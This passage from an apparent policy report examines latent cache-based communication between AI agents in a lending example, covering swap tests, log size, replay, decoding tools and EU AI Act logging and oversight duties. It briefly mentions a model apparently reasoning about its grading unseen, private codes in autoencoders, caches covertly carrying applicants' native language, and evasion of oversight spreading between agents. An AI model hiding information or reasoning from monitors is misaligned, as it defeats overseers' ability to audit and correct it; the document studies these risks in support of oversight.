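Higher accuracy does not prove that one agent passed useful information to another, because the receiver might do better merely from having extra material of the right kind. Giving the receiver the wrong message is one way to check. If the scoring agent received another applicant's cache and still produced a score of 581, the original cache had probably contributed nothing specific to this applicant.

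Zhang and Emu ran this test on LatentMAS in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026). They gave the receiver no message, the right message, a message from another problem in the same set, or a message it had generated itself with a similar amount of computation. They also measured whether a message revealed that the sender's answer was correct, and how much the receiver's predictions changed when they removed or swapped the message.

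The table splits the effect on accuracy, in percentage points, into the part that remained when the message came from another problem and the part that appeared only with the right message.

| Problems | Model size, parameters | Total effect | Remains with another problem's message | Added by the right message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 4 billion | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| School mathematics | 8 billion | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
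| Competition mathematics | 4 billion | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| Competition mathematics | 8 billion | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

On competition mathematics, more than half of the smaller model's gain remained when the message was about a different problem. On school mathematics, the total effect for the same model was close to zero because a harmful effect and a useful one nearly cancelled out. On a multiple-choice science test, the effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

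A model can also benefit from a message without needing another agent to send it. On school mathematics, the smaller model did about as well with a message it had generated itself as with the sender's. On competition mathematics, however, the larger model did 10 points better with the sender's message than with its own. These estimates are rough because each comparison used only 40 to 100 problems. For example, the 6.67 points in the table could plausibly be anything from 0.4 to 12.5.

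Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) ran a larger test in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, with 500 questions per condition in each of several runs, and found that the content of the message mattered when the receiver lacked facts it needed. In one part, the sender saw four made-up facts that the receiver needed but could not see. An 8-billion-parameter model answered every question correctly with the right cache. With a cache built from irrelevant facts, it got 23% to 25% right, about what guessing among four options would give. On ordinary test questions, which the receiver could solve alone, swapping the caches made almost no difference. On medical questions, blanking out the cache lowered the score by 14.7 points, while sending the wrong one lowered it by 0.4.

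The lender's scoring agent is more like the receiver that cannot see the facts, because it never reads the payslips and would depend on the income agent's cache. When Cheng and colleagues sent such a receiver the wrong cache, about 64% of its answers matched the facts of the other case. A scoring agent could likewise score one applicant on another's income, and nobody would notice by looking at the numbers. The lender would need to attach the application's identifier to every cache and check it on arrival.

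Other channels did worse on the same test. KVComm, which passes on only some of the layers, delivered part of the information. The released version of Cache-to-Cache delivered none that the test could detect. It produced 114 to 117 correct answers out of 500 with the right cache and 104 to 126 with the wrong one. This may be because its design assumes that both models have read the same text. A lender cannot infer from good benchmark results that a channel transmits the facts of a case, but it can run the swap test on its own system.

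### Research or products

Latent channels appear to be used only in research so far. No company seems to have announced a product in which agents exchange hidden states or caches instead of messages, and Liu treats deployment as an open problem. Firms could, however, use such channels internally without saying so.

To use these channels, a developer needs access to the internals of both models, which a customer who rents a model over the internet doesn't normally have. Most of the methods also require both agents to use the same model. A lender that ran an openly available model on its own machines would face neither problem, and some research groups have published their code. The A2A protocol could carry a cache, since its messages can contain raw bytes.

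When many requests to an ordinary service begin with the same long instructions, the software can save computation by processing the instructions once and reusing the cache. The text that produced the cache still exists, so a log of the text is still complete. In LatentMAS, by contrast, part of the cache comes from hidden states that have no corresponding text.

### The size of the log

The size of a cache follows from the model's design. Take a model with 32 layers, each of which stores keys and values in 8 groups, known as heads, of 128 numbers. At 2 bytes per number, one token needs:

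2 (key and value) × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes

A hand-off of 1,000 tokens therefore takes about 131 MB. As text, the same tokens take about 4 kB, roughly 33,000 times less. The table shows the figures for larger volumes and for some smaller alternatives with the same model.

| What the lender logs | One hand-off | A million hand-offs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens of text | 4 kB | 4 GB |
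| One hidden state of 4,096 numbers | 8 kB | 8 GB |
| 40 hidden states | 328 kB | 328 GB |
| Cache for 1,000 tokens, compressed to a sixth | 22 MB | 22 TB |
| Cache for 1,000 tokens | 131 MB | 131 TB |

With three hand-offs per application, the lender would reach a million hand-offs after about 333,000 applications. Total storage could be higher in LatentMAS, where each agent adds to the cache it received. If every agent added 1,000 tokens, the three hand-offs would contain 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, or 786 MB per application. Logging only what each agent added would halve that.

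Storage costs alone would not stop a large bank from keeping the caches. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte a month, a bank that made a million 1,000-token hand-offs a month and kept each cache for six months would store 786 TB and pay about $15,700 a month. If it kept each cache for five years, it would eventually pay about $157,000 a month. Storing the equivalent text would cost a few dollars a month.

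Size also affects whether the channel saves time. According to Liu, it does only if writing and reading text would take longer than setting up the transfer and moving, converting and inserting the numbers. Moving 131 MB takes about a tenth of a second at 10 gigabits per second, but more than ten seconds at 100 megabits per second. Researchers therefore try to shrink what agents send. *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* (2026), for example, compresses LatentMAS's caches before passing them on. A lender that did this should log the compressed cache, because the receiving agent used that version.

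### Keeping the numbers for replay

The most exact record contains the numbers themselves and everything needed to rerun the receiving agent on them. That includes the exact model version, the agent's instructions, the layers and token positions the numbers came from, their precision, and the settings for random choices. Zhang and Emu report that repeated runs with identical settings reproduced the output bit for bit. All their runs used the same type of hardware, so a lender that changed its machines might see small differences.

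If the software that carries the message also logs a hash of it, the lender can show that the stored numbers are the ones the scoring agent received. Liu cites evidence that checking only the visible text can miss an altered cache, while checking the numbers can catch it.

Replay shows that the stored cache leads to a score of 581, but not what the cache means. The lender could still use replay to test how the bank statements affect the score, without interpreting the numbers in the cache. It could change the two low months to 3,000, run the income agent again and pass the new cache to the scoring agent. If the score rose to 621, the low months had lowered the original score by 40 points.

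This works only while the lender can still run the old model. Unlike text, the stored numbers become almost useless if the supplier withdraws the model after a year, since another model would generally interpret them differently.

The lender can use less storage by keeping the text that each agent read and the hidden states it generated, then recalculating the cache when someone needs it. The same model produces the same keys and values from the same inputs, apart from rounding. For 1,000 tokens of text and 40 hidden states, this takes about a third of a megabyte instead of more than 131 megabytes. The recalculated cache is a reconstruction of the message, so the lender should also keep a hash of the original and check whether the two match exactly.

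### Translating the numbers into words

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take in another model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally, and answer questions about them in words. An investigator might ask such a model whether the income agent treated the applicant's pay as irregular.

Natural language autoencoders describe a model's hidden state without needing a question about it. One model turns the hidden state into text, another tries to rebuild it from that text, and training rewards both for a close match. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that developers commonly use them to audit models before release. While training Claude Opus 4.8, for example, Anthropic's researchers found cases in which the model appeared to reason about how someone would grade it, although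 neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned grading.

Such tools can reveal things that no message would contain. Bazzani and Mossing asked a model to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English. It usually did better working from descriptions of its own hidden states than from the essays. A lender therefore has reason to look inside a cache, because the income agent's numbers might convey an applicant's native language to the scoring agent even if the income agent would never put it in a written message.

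The descriptions are not reliable enough to serve as the record, though, because they often contain invented details. Producing them for every token of a long transcript also takes too much computation. Chen (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that, with standard training, the descriptions became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also included more unsupported details. According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), an oracle's stated confidence can be a poor guide to whether it is right, so a reader cannot rely on the tool to flag its own mistakes.

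A close match between the original and rebuilt hidden states also does not show that the decoded text is accurate. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) examined a published autoencoder that scored 0.84 on a scale from 0 for chance to 1 for a perfect match. Replacing specific claims in its descriptions with false ones made the match noticeably worse for only about 2% of the claims. That figure is a lower bound, because the test misses some claims that matter. In small artificial examples, the two halves of an autoencoder developed private codes, using words in ways that differed from their ordinary meanings. If this happened in a lender's system, "self-employed" in the decoded log might mean irregular pay.

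Dingeto's remedy is to train the original model so that a simple test can read chosen facts from its hidden states. On a model with 160 million parameters, such a test scored a true claim above a false one about 96% of the time. The lender could choose "income is irregular" as one of those facts, but it would have to decide before training which facts mattered.

All these tools describe the hidden states of a single model. It is not yet known whether they work equally well on a cache that one agent passes to another. A lender that logs decoded text should therefore label it as an interpretation and keep the original numbers, so that they can be decoded later with a better tool.

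### Writing text alongside

An agent can also write text alongside the hidden states it sends. In LatentMAS's "debug mode", each agent generates hidden states and, separately, a written answer from the same input. The hidden states go to the next agent, and the text goes to whoever is checking the system.

Zou and colleagues give an example in which a doll costs as much as three $5 action figures. The system misread the question, added the price of a $4 toy car to the price of the doll, and answered $54 instead of $50. The text from the third of four agents contained this mistake, and the second agent's text hinted at it, so a reader could see roughly where the answer went wrong.

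In a manual check of 100 cases, the text was right in 77 of the 80 cases where the final answer was right, and contained an error in 18 of the 20 where the answer was wrong. This is encouraging, but it does not establish that the text matched what the hidden states conveyed. The text and the answer could tend to be right or wrong together simply because some problems are harder than others.

The agent produces the text as a separate piece of work, so the text could read "two low months; treat as irregular" while the cache carried both that finding and the applicant's native language. A hybrid channel of the kind Liu recommends would use a cryptographic signature to tie the text to the numbers. The signature would prove that the agent had sent them together, but not that they meant the same thing.

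Writing the text summaries also uses up much of the computation that the latent channel saves, though the system could still be faster because the next agent doesn't have to wait for them. The lender could test how much the summaries leave out by giving the scoring agent only the summaries for a sample of applications and comparing the scores. Large differences would show that the cache had affected the score in ways the summaries did not capture. If the scores nearly always matched, speed would be the only reason to send the cache.

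## Whether the law requires messages that people can read

A lender that passes caches between its agents can store them, replay them and, with some risk of error, decode them. No provision of the EU AI Act says whether that is good enough. The case for a legal duty to use readable messages has to combine several articles, and it runs as follows:

1. The lender's agents together form one high-risk system.
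2. What they pass to each other is among the events relevant to the purposes of logging.
3. A record serves those purposes only if a competent person can tell from it what one agent conveyed to another.
4. Nobody can tell that from a latent channel.

Therefore the agents must use a legible channel.

### One system or several

The lender's four agents probably form one system, since the Commission's draft guidelines combine agents that serve a shared high-risk purpose. A provider would gain less than it might expect by arguing that they are separate systems. Article 13(1), as the European Commission publishes it, requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". If the income agent were a high-risk system of its own, its message to the scoring agent would be its output, and it would be very hard to argue that a block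 of numbers met this requirement.

If the four agents are one system, the messages between them are internal steps, and the system's output is the score or the refusal. Treating the agents as one system, which puts the whole chain under one logging duty, therefore also means that the Act's clearest rule on interpretability does not apply to the messages.

### Whether inputs, outputs and actions are enough

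A provider could reply that it doesn't need to log the messages. If the log contains the application, the bank statements, the score of 581 and the refusal, the lender can compare approval rates for men and women, notice a sudden rise in refusals, and rerun an application with the two low months changed. The guide *Record-keeping* gives this reply some support, because it derives the data to record from the risk assessment and the intended purpose, so that the firm can detect deviations from safe operation. The messages are unnecessary for that purpose if the outputs reveal every deviation that matters.

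The reply works for faults that show up in totals, but one agent's fault can hide another's. Suppose the income agent penalises parental leave while the scoring agent favours long service, which is more common among the lender's female applicants. Approval rates for men and women could match even though women with short service were refused loans because of their leave. The income agent's findings would show this at once. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also holds that an agent's audit trail must reconstruct "an extended decision and action chain" and not only an output, though it sets out research priorities and has no legal force.

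Latent systems may never produce an "irregular" mark, because a cache can have the same effect on the score without any agent setting a field or writing a word. The provider can then argue that a duty to record events is not a duty to create them. The word "events" alone supports that argument, but Article 12(2) requires logging in order to ensure a suitable level of traceability, and a provider that designs its system to produce no recordable event must still ensure that traceability somehow. The second premise therefore seems right for findings on which a later agent relies, but it is too broad for everything else the agents exchange.

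### Events and their meaning

Article 12 does not state that a person must understand the events in a log. The best textual support for the third premise is recital 71, which Punzi and colleagues cite alongside the article. It describes "comprehensible information" on how systems perform throughout their lifetime as essential to traceability. However, the recital then discusses technical documentation and mentions logs only in a separate sentence that begins with "Furthermore". Also, a recital can help to interpret an article but cannot add a duty to it.

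The premise also depends on people doing the work that the log is meant to support. Software can count refusals, compare two versions of an agent and raise an alarm without anyone reading the entries. Someone has to understand the alarm, but that is a much weaker requirement than having to understand the entries themselves.

Janssen's technical report *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* offers a more exact version of the premise, called the evidentiary-adequacy criterion. It starts from a determination *D*, a yes-or-no finding of fact about particular events. A record *E* answers *D* if there is some procedure *f* for which *f(E)* gives the correct answer in every case within *D*'s scope. Many legal findings have the same form: did an event of type *X*, in legal category *C*, stand in relation *R* to an event of type *Y*? Under the criterion, *E* can answer such a question only if it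 contains two things, explicitly or in an equivalent form:

- a typing, which places the recorded events in category *C*
- the relation *R*, such as where information came from or whether a permission was still valid

The report applies this to four questions and a bare log, which contains only actions, their times and whether the system permitted them.

| Question | What a bare log shows | What it lacks |
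|---|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the firm's control? | A transfer took place | The category of the data and the kind of boundary |
| Could a person have intervened? | The action went ahead | Whether anyone had the authority and the time |
| Did an information barrier hold? | One agent read a file and another sent a message | Whether the message derived from the file |
| Was delegated authority valid? | An agent used it | Whether anyone had revoked or limited it |

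The reasoning behind each row can be shown with two refusals that have identical bare logs. An underwriter on duty could have stopped the letter in one case, but nobody could have in the other. Any procedure that works from the log alone must give the same answer for both, so it is wrong about one of them.

This follows almost directly from how the report defines a bare log, and Janssen concedes that the criterion may be trivial if the logs firms already keep contain typing and relations. A planned experiment, for which the report gives no results, would test the criterion with three panels of experts. One panel would see only an action log, another would also see where information came from, and the last would see the legal categories as well. If the first panel did as well as the last on questions that depend on a relation, the criterion would be false or trivial.

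The criterion supports readable messages less than it first appears to, because the procedure *f* can be a computer program. An entry such as "category: health data; derived from: step 1" would satisfy the criterion even if nobody could read the message itself, so the criterion supports labels and links more than prose. It also excludes fairness, non-discrimination and explainability, because these are not findings about particular events. It could help establish whether a benefit payment on one applicant's bank statement influenced what the scoring agent received, but not whether the lender treats women fairly.

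Latent channels are close to the limit of what the criterion covers. In Janssen's example of an information barrier, one agent can read confidential documents about a deal, and another can send messages to a trading desk. Each action is permitted, and the barrier is breached only if information from the documents reaches the desk. If the agents exchange a cache, the software that moves it can record which agent produced it and when, but not whether it conveyed anything about the deal. According to the report, its criterion does not capture a model's internal latent state unless somebody instruments the channel. A cautious firm could treat every such cache as contaminated. Its log could then prove that the barrier held on days when no cache crossed it, but could not show whether it held on other days.

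Janssen calls Article 14 "the stronger anchor" and does not claim that Article 12 requires typed records. If a question cannot be answered from a record, a firm cannot use that record as evidence that effective oversight was possible on that question. A record that does contain an answer does not prove that effective oversight was possible, since it can have the right structure and still be false or reach the overseer too late.

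### What an overseer needs to see

Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must enable the overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor its operation for anomalies and unexpected performance
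- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system safely

An underwriter can override a refusal without seeing any message between agents. She opens the payslips, finds that the two low months were parental leave and approves the loan. To interpret the score of 581, she needs to know that the minimum is 600 and roughly what lowers a score.

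Readable messages matter most in monitoring for anomalies, because a strange message can itself be the anomaly. If the income agent started to mention applicants' native language, an overseer who sampled text messages would probably notice, but the same information in a cache might go unnoticed for years. The overseer can still catch some faults without reading the channel. For example, an identifier on each cache would show if the scoring agent had received another applicant's data.

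The clause on interpreting output refers to "the interpretation tools and methods available". A provider whose system uses a latent channel could cite this to justify using a decoding tool, or to argue that nobody can expect an interpretation if no tool for it exists. A supervisor could fairly answer that the provider chose to use that channel.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that Article 14(4) naively assumes that people can follow an agent's relevant behaviour in real time. Readable messages would not make that assumption true, even if the Act rests on it and so could be read as requiring providers to make it true. The lender's four agents finish an application in under seven seconds, so nobody reads their messages before the letter goes out, whatever form the messages take. Holding every step for approval would comply with the wording of Article 14 but defeat its purpose, according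 to *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026). Oversight of a fast system therefore has to consist largely of alarms, samples and the power to stop it, and readable messages make the samples more informative.

Readable messages can also mislead. An agent may present a confident narrative that encourages automation bias, according to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026). *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites research in which ways of evading oversight spread from one agent to another through ordinary channels. Readable messages therefore do not guarantee oversight, and Article 14 requires them only where the overseers have no other adequate way to detect a serious fault.

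### What the deployer has to do

*Regulating AI Agents* reads the law as requiring deployers to assign oversight to competent people, but not to put the provider's oversight measures into practice. That reading is probably too narrow, because the instructions for use must describe those measures and deployers must take appropriate steps to follow the instructions. The European Commission's *Article 26* also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources for "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which makes little sense if they need not implement them. So if a vendor's instructions require an underwriter to check the income agent's finding before each refusal, the lender needs that finding in a form the underwriter can read.

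Article 26(5), on monitoring, depends on the instructions in the same way and does not separately require messages to be readable. Deployers monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", so the provider largely decides what they watch. If the provider instructs the lender to compare refusal rates every week, the lender can do so without the messages.

### Explaining a refusal

The articles on transparency and oversight govern what providers and deployers owe each other, while Article 86 gives a right to the person affected by a decision. If a deployer bases a decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, and the decision has serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (European Commission's *Article 86*).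 The consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for the right, insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

The right to an explanation under Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide one. For consumer credit, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) concludes that Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive applies instead. That provision requires lenders to explain the creditworthiness assessment clearly and comprehensibly, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that data-protection law adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research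 programme, expects Article 86 to remain less prominent than that older right. Article 86 will probably matter more for uses such as recruitment than for consumer loans.

Article 86 also takes effect before the logging duties. It applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, and the client alert *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports the same date for provisions that the 2026 amendment did not postpone. A recruiter may therefore have to give a rejected candidate an explanation well over a year before Article 12 requires a log to base it on.

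A lender can explain much about a decision without reading its agents' messages. Górski describes several technical methods, including counterfactual explanations, which identify a change in the input that would have reversed the outcome. The lender could rerun the application with pay of 3,000 in every month and tell the applicant that she would then have scored 621 and received the loan. This explanation would be true and useful, but it would not tell her whether the system lowered her score because of irregular pay itself or because of something it associated with parental leave.

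Górski argues that technical explanations, especially formulas and weights, often fail consumers, and that the right to an explanation should include a legal justification for the decision. A lender could not meet that standard by printing out a cache or by showing the applicant the message "treat as irregular", because the justification lies in the lender's policy and in its evidence that irregular earners default more often. On this reading, the lender needs to give better reasons as well as keep better records, and a readable channel provides only part of what the applicant is entitled to.

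### From the record to the channel

The fourth premise is a claim about technology, and it is largely true today because the tools that translate hidden states into words still add details that the states don't contain. It could become false without any change in the law, because if a dependable decoder existed, a stored cache might count as the "functionally equivalent form" that Janssen's criterion allows.

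Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because the premises are about what record is kept, not how the agents communicate. A lender could let its agents exchange caches and still produce an understandable record, for example by having each agent write down its finding, as long as the lender could show that the text was accurate. At most, the argument establishes a duty to keep an understandable record of the findings that matter.

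### Why two agents and not two layers

Each layer of a language model passes thousands of numbers to the next. A lender that used a single large model for the whole assessment would not log those numbers, and nothing in the Act suggests that it should. It is therefore unclear why the same kind of numbers should require a readable record when one agent passes them to another.

The comparison is closest in LatentMAS, where all the agents can run on one model and each uses the previous agent's cache as if it had read the material itself. Article 15(4) gives the objection some support, because it requires resilience against faults "within the system or the environment in which the system operates" and does not single out faults between components. A special rule for agents could also make supervision harder. The lender could avoid the rule by merging its four agents into one model, which would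 leave a supervisor with fewer places to inspect.

One reply is that agents, unlike the layers of a network, have assigned roles. The lender's documentation gives the income agent the job of deciding whether an applicant's income is regular, so its result has a meaning in the lending policy. This is a good reason to record results where a role ends. But it applies equally to a single model told to check the income first and then calculate the score, so it does not make the boundary between agents special.

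Another reply is that somebody chose what each agent could see and do, and can answer for that choice. Sub-agents may have hidden prompts, separate memories and their own credentials, so *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* treats them as possible new trust boundaries. *Agentic process evidence* similarly observes that, in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the agents' isolation, access to tools and task boundaries were properties of the surrounding software, not of the model's weights. The reply is strongest where two firms run the agents, because a message then also passes from one firm's responsibility to another's. But latent channels are most practical where one firm controls all the models, and the reply is weakest there.

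The best of the replies may be that agents can be replaced separately. The lender can give the income agent new instructions or a new model without changing the scoring agent, whereas nobody buys a replacement for a single layer of a neural network. To judge whether such a change is a substantial modification, the lender has to compare the outputs of the old and new versions. If the agents exchange text, it can see that the share of "irregular" findings rose from 8% to 20%. With caches, it can compare only the resulting scores, and the effect of a change in one finding may be hard to detect among the effects of many others.

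These replies give a reason to keep a record at the boundary between agents, which is a sensible place for one, but no reason why the record has to be the message itself or why the message has to be text. The symmetry objection therefore defeats a general ban on unread numbers, but not a duty to make important findings recoverable, because that duty would apply equally to one model and to four agents.

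### Direct and indirect mandates

A direct mandate would make an unreadable channel a breach in itself. None of Articles 12, 13, 14, 26 and 86 does this.

The law can indirectly require readable messages because the provider has to prove that it complies. Under Article 16(k), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider must demonstrate on a reasoned request that its system meets the requirements, which include traceability and human oversight. Failing to do so is itself a breach that can lead to a fine. Article 21 requires the provider to supply the necessary information in a language that the authority can easily understand, but for the logs it requires only access. A lender may hand over a log full of numbers, but it still has to explain in words how its system meets the requirements. If it cannot do that without readable messages, it needs them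 in practice. Following a harmonised standard would shift the burden of proof to the authority, but only for the requirements that the standard covers.

These articles impose neither requirement on systems outside the high-risk classes, such as one that assesses loans to companies. Sector rules may still require human-readable copies of some records, but they do not govern how agents communicate.

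### Three versions of the lending system

How the indirect mandate affects the lender depends on how the lender's agents communicate. The table's assessments are interpretations, because no court or supervisor appears to have ruled on such a system.

| Version | What the log shows about the refusal | Main weakness | Pressure to add readable records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text messages, all stored | The income finding, the deduction of 40 points and the score | The text may omit something that influenced an agent | Little |
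| Latent messages, with logged actions | Which agents ran, in what order, and the score of 581 | Nothing shows why the score was 581 | Strong |
| Latent messages, with text at decision points | The income finding, the deduction and the score | The text may not match the cache | Little, if the lender has tested the match |

The text version is the easiest to defend, although the law does not require it. Its advantage disappears if the lender deletes the messages or fills them with codes that nobody can look up.

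If messages are latent and only actions are logged, the lender has to rely on tests. It could submit 1,000 pairs of invented applications that differ only in whether the low months were parental leave, and show that both members of each pair received the same score. It could also rerun the refused application. A supervisor might accept this evidence, so the design is not unlawful in itself. But such tests can miss a factor that nobody thought to vary, and a rerun needs the old model. The log also doesn't show that the scoring agent relied on irregular income, which the refusal letter gives as the reason. A supervisor could reasonably find the log inadequate for a system that refuses people without human involvement, though it might be enough if an underwriter checks the system's results against the original documents.

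In the remaining version, the agents exchange caches but also write text at decision points, which are hand-offs where an agent decides something that the lending policy treats as a reason for the outcome. In this example, the decision points are the income finding, the deduction and the final decision, so each application needs only three short entries.

The lender can make these entries more trustworthy by using them to produce the result. If ordinary software reads "irregular" from the text and deducts the 40 points, the entry causes the deduction and cannot differ from it. The cache might still influence the rest of the score, perhaps by penalising irregular income a second time, so the lender should also score a sample of applications without the cache.

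The Commission's planned guidance on compliance could still change this assessment. In *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) expect it to follow the draft guidance on classification. If the compliance guidance treats findings passed between components as events, a lender will find it very hard to defend logging only actions. If it mentions only inputs and outputs, the lender could keep its latent channel and rely on its tests.

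## How firms read their duties and what pulls against logging

A lender can defend its system more easily if it has an understandable record of each finding its agents made. Whether it has one often depends on choices made without the AI Act in mind, such as a toolkit's default settings or how long a vendor stores traces. No published survey appears to measure how firms log exchanges between agents. The available evidence comes from product documentation, one company's account of its compliance work, and banks' statements about who should hold their logs.

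### What agent software records by default

OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, the Agents SDK, records a trace by default. According to OpenAI's *Integrations and observability*, the trace usually contains each model call, each tool call with its output, and each hand-off. Developers can switch tracing off, or keep it and leave out sensitive content.

Microsoft's Agent Framework began with the opposite defaults, with both tracing and content capture off, according to Microsoft's *Observability* in June 2026. By August, according to Openlayer, a company that sells monitoring tools, tracing was on by default but the framework still left out prompts, replies and tool results. Microsoft advises developers to capture this content only during development and testing, because it may expose users' information. A lender that followed this advice could show that its four agents had run, but not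 why they refused the applicant.

Other products differ just as much in what they log by default. Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for renting models, does not log requests and responses unless customers turn logging on. Tools from the monitoring company Sentry collect prompts, replies and tool results by default, and Sentry's *Data Privacy* explains how customers can stop this. Two lenders with identical agents could therefore have very different records if their developers chose different tools.

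OpenTelemetry's conventions also leave content out by default. But for production systems that handle sensitive content, its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends storing messages separately and putting a reference in the trace. That suits the lender better than Microsoft's advice because it preserves the content while limiting who can read it.

Many firms also save money by keeping only a sample of their traces. One trace in ten is enough to find a slow server, but would leave a lender with no trace for about 90% of its loan refusals.

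### How long traces last

A trace is useful in a dispute only if it still exists when the dispute starts. LangSmith, LangChain's tracing service, stores traces for 14 days by default. After that, LangChain's support staff cannot restore them, according to *Can I recover deleted traces in LangSmith?* Customers can buy longer retention periods, which are listed in LangChain's *Data retention*. The table compares these periods with those in Datadog's *Data Retention Periods* and in the documentation of Langfuse, an open-source tracing tool.

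| Service | Default period | Longest period |
|---|---|---|
| LangSmith, hosted by LangChain | 14 days | 180 days, for traces since 14 September 2026 |
| Datadog, traces of agents in production | 15 days | 90 days |
| Langfuse | No automatic deletion | No limit, but hosted plans let customers view only the last 30 days to three years |

If the refused applicant complained three weeks after receiving her letter, the trace would already be gone under the default settings of LangSmith or Datadog.

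Articles 19 and 26(6) of the AI Act set a minimum of six months for keeping logs, which is 181 to 184 days depending on the starting date. The longest retention period on hosted LangSmith is at most a few days too short, and Datadog's is about three months too short. A lender that uses either service needs to copy its logs elsewhere, or run LangSmith on its own servers, where its administrator can choose the retention period. It should do so before the duty begins, because a new setting applies only to new traces.

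LangChain charges roughly ten times less for traces with the short retention period. Unless the customer opts out, it also automatically extends a trace's retention when certain automated checks score it. Whether the trace of a refusal is kept longer could therefore depend on whether a quality check happened to select it.

### Zero data retention

Under a zero data retention arrangement, a model vendor does not store a customer's prompts or the model's replies after processing them. Without this arrangement, OpenAI, for example, normally keeps them for up to 30 days to detect abuse. The income agent's message becomes part of the scoring agent's prompt, so the vendor's copy can include messages between the agents.

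OpenAI does not offer zero data retention for its hosted agents and conversation threads, whose contents it stores until the customer deletes them. A lender that runs its agents on its own servers and sends OpenAI individual requests can qualify. Even then, OpenAI may hold encrypted keys and values from the prompts for up to 24 hours to process repeated prompts faster. OpenAI's own tracing tool is unavailable to customers with zero data retention, so the lender would need another one.

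Zero data retention applies only to the vendor's copy, so the lender must still keep the logs under its own control. Even without zero data retention, the lender couldn't rely on the vendor's 30-day copy, because the vendor keeps it for its own purposes and deletes it five months too early.

Vendors disagreed during 2026 over retaining prompts and outputs. On 9 June, Anthropic began keeping those of its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers that previously had zero data retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as hundreds of slight variations on one forbidden prompt. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed automated systems that look for such patterns while the content stays in customer-controlled storage. Axios' *OpenAI previews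 zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presented this as a split between the two companies.

Anthropic then relaxed its data retention requirement, a change that *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributes to pushback from business customers. The headline overstates the change, because Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed 30-day retention as the default in November. Eligible customers can use zero data retention for a limited time, and only for their "own internal business applications". A system for assessing loan applicants may not qualify.

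The long-term replacement lets customers store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* quotes Wells Fargo as saying that its logs stay in "a Wells-managed environment under Wells-managed keys". Customers had complained that letting another company hold their data meant notifying their own clients and changing contracts. Many also work under rules about who may see certain material, such as privileged legal documents. These accounts come from a vendor's announcement, so they are weak evidence that the product works well. They are better evidence that banks object to somebody else holding the logs rather than to logging itself.

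If a European lender stores this monitoring data in its own account, the data comes under the lender's control. To the extent that the data counts as an automatically generated log of a high-risk system, Article 26(6) would then require the lender to keep it for at least six months, even if the vendor's safety checks needed only 30 days.

### One company's experience

*Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that installed Langfuse to find faults and to meet Article 12. The work took about 32 person-hours over two working days. One engineer found the traces useful for customer support because customers often described errors incompletely.

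The company concluded that it could now record events relevant to identifying risks and to post-market monitoring. To close the remaining gap, it would have to change how it authenticated users and logged their activity, which might conflict with data privacy. This is one company's assessment of itself, but it suggests that installing a tracing tool can be easier and quicker than deciding what to record about whom.

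Uncertainty about the law adds to the difficulty. *From Obligation to Specification* (2026) surveyed practitioners who work on software requirements. Respondents were unsure how to apply the AI Act's provisions to particular projects and often lacked time to work it out. The survey did not examine agents' logs.

### How advisers and vendors read the texts

Advisers can read the same FINRA report very differently. Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025) tells American brokers that outputs alone are insufficient and that they "must preserve the underlying telemetry", the detailed data on how a system reached its result. FINRA only suggested keeping logs and tracking agents' actions, and said it was creating no new requirements. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) says FINRA encourages firms to take these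 steps, which is much closer to FINRA's wording.

Snell & Wilmer also advises brokers to treat logs of tool calls, data retrieval and "decision pathways" as records under Rule 17a-4. This advice is defensible given a broker's duty of reasonable supervision, but it overstates the law. The rule lists the kinds of record a broker must preserve, and telemetry as such is not among them. A broker that followed the advice would also have to store a great deal of customer data for years.

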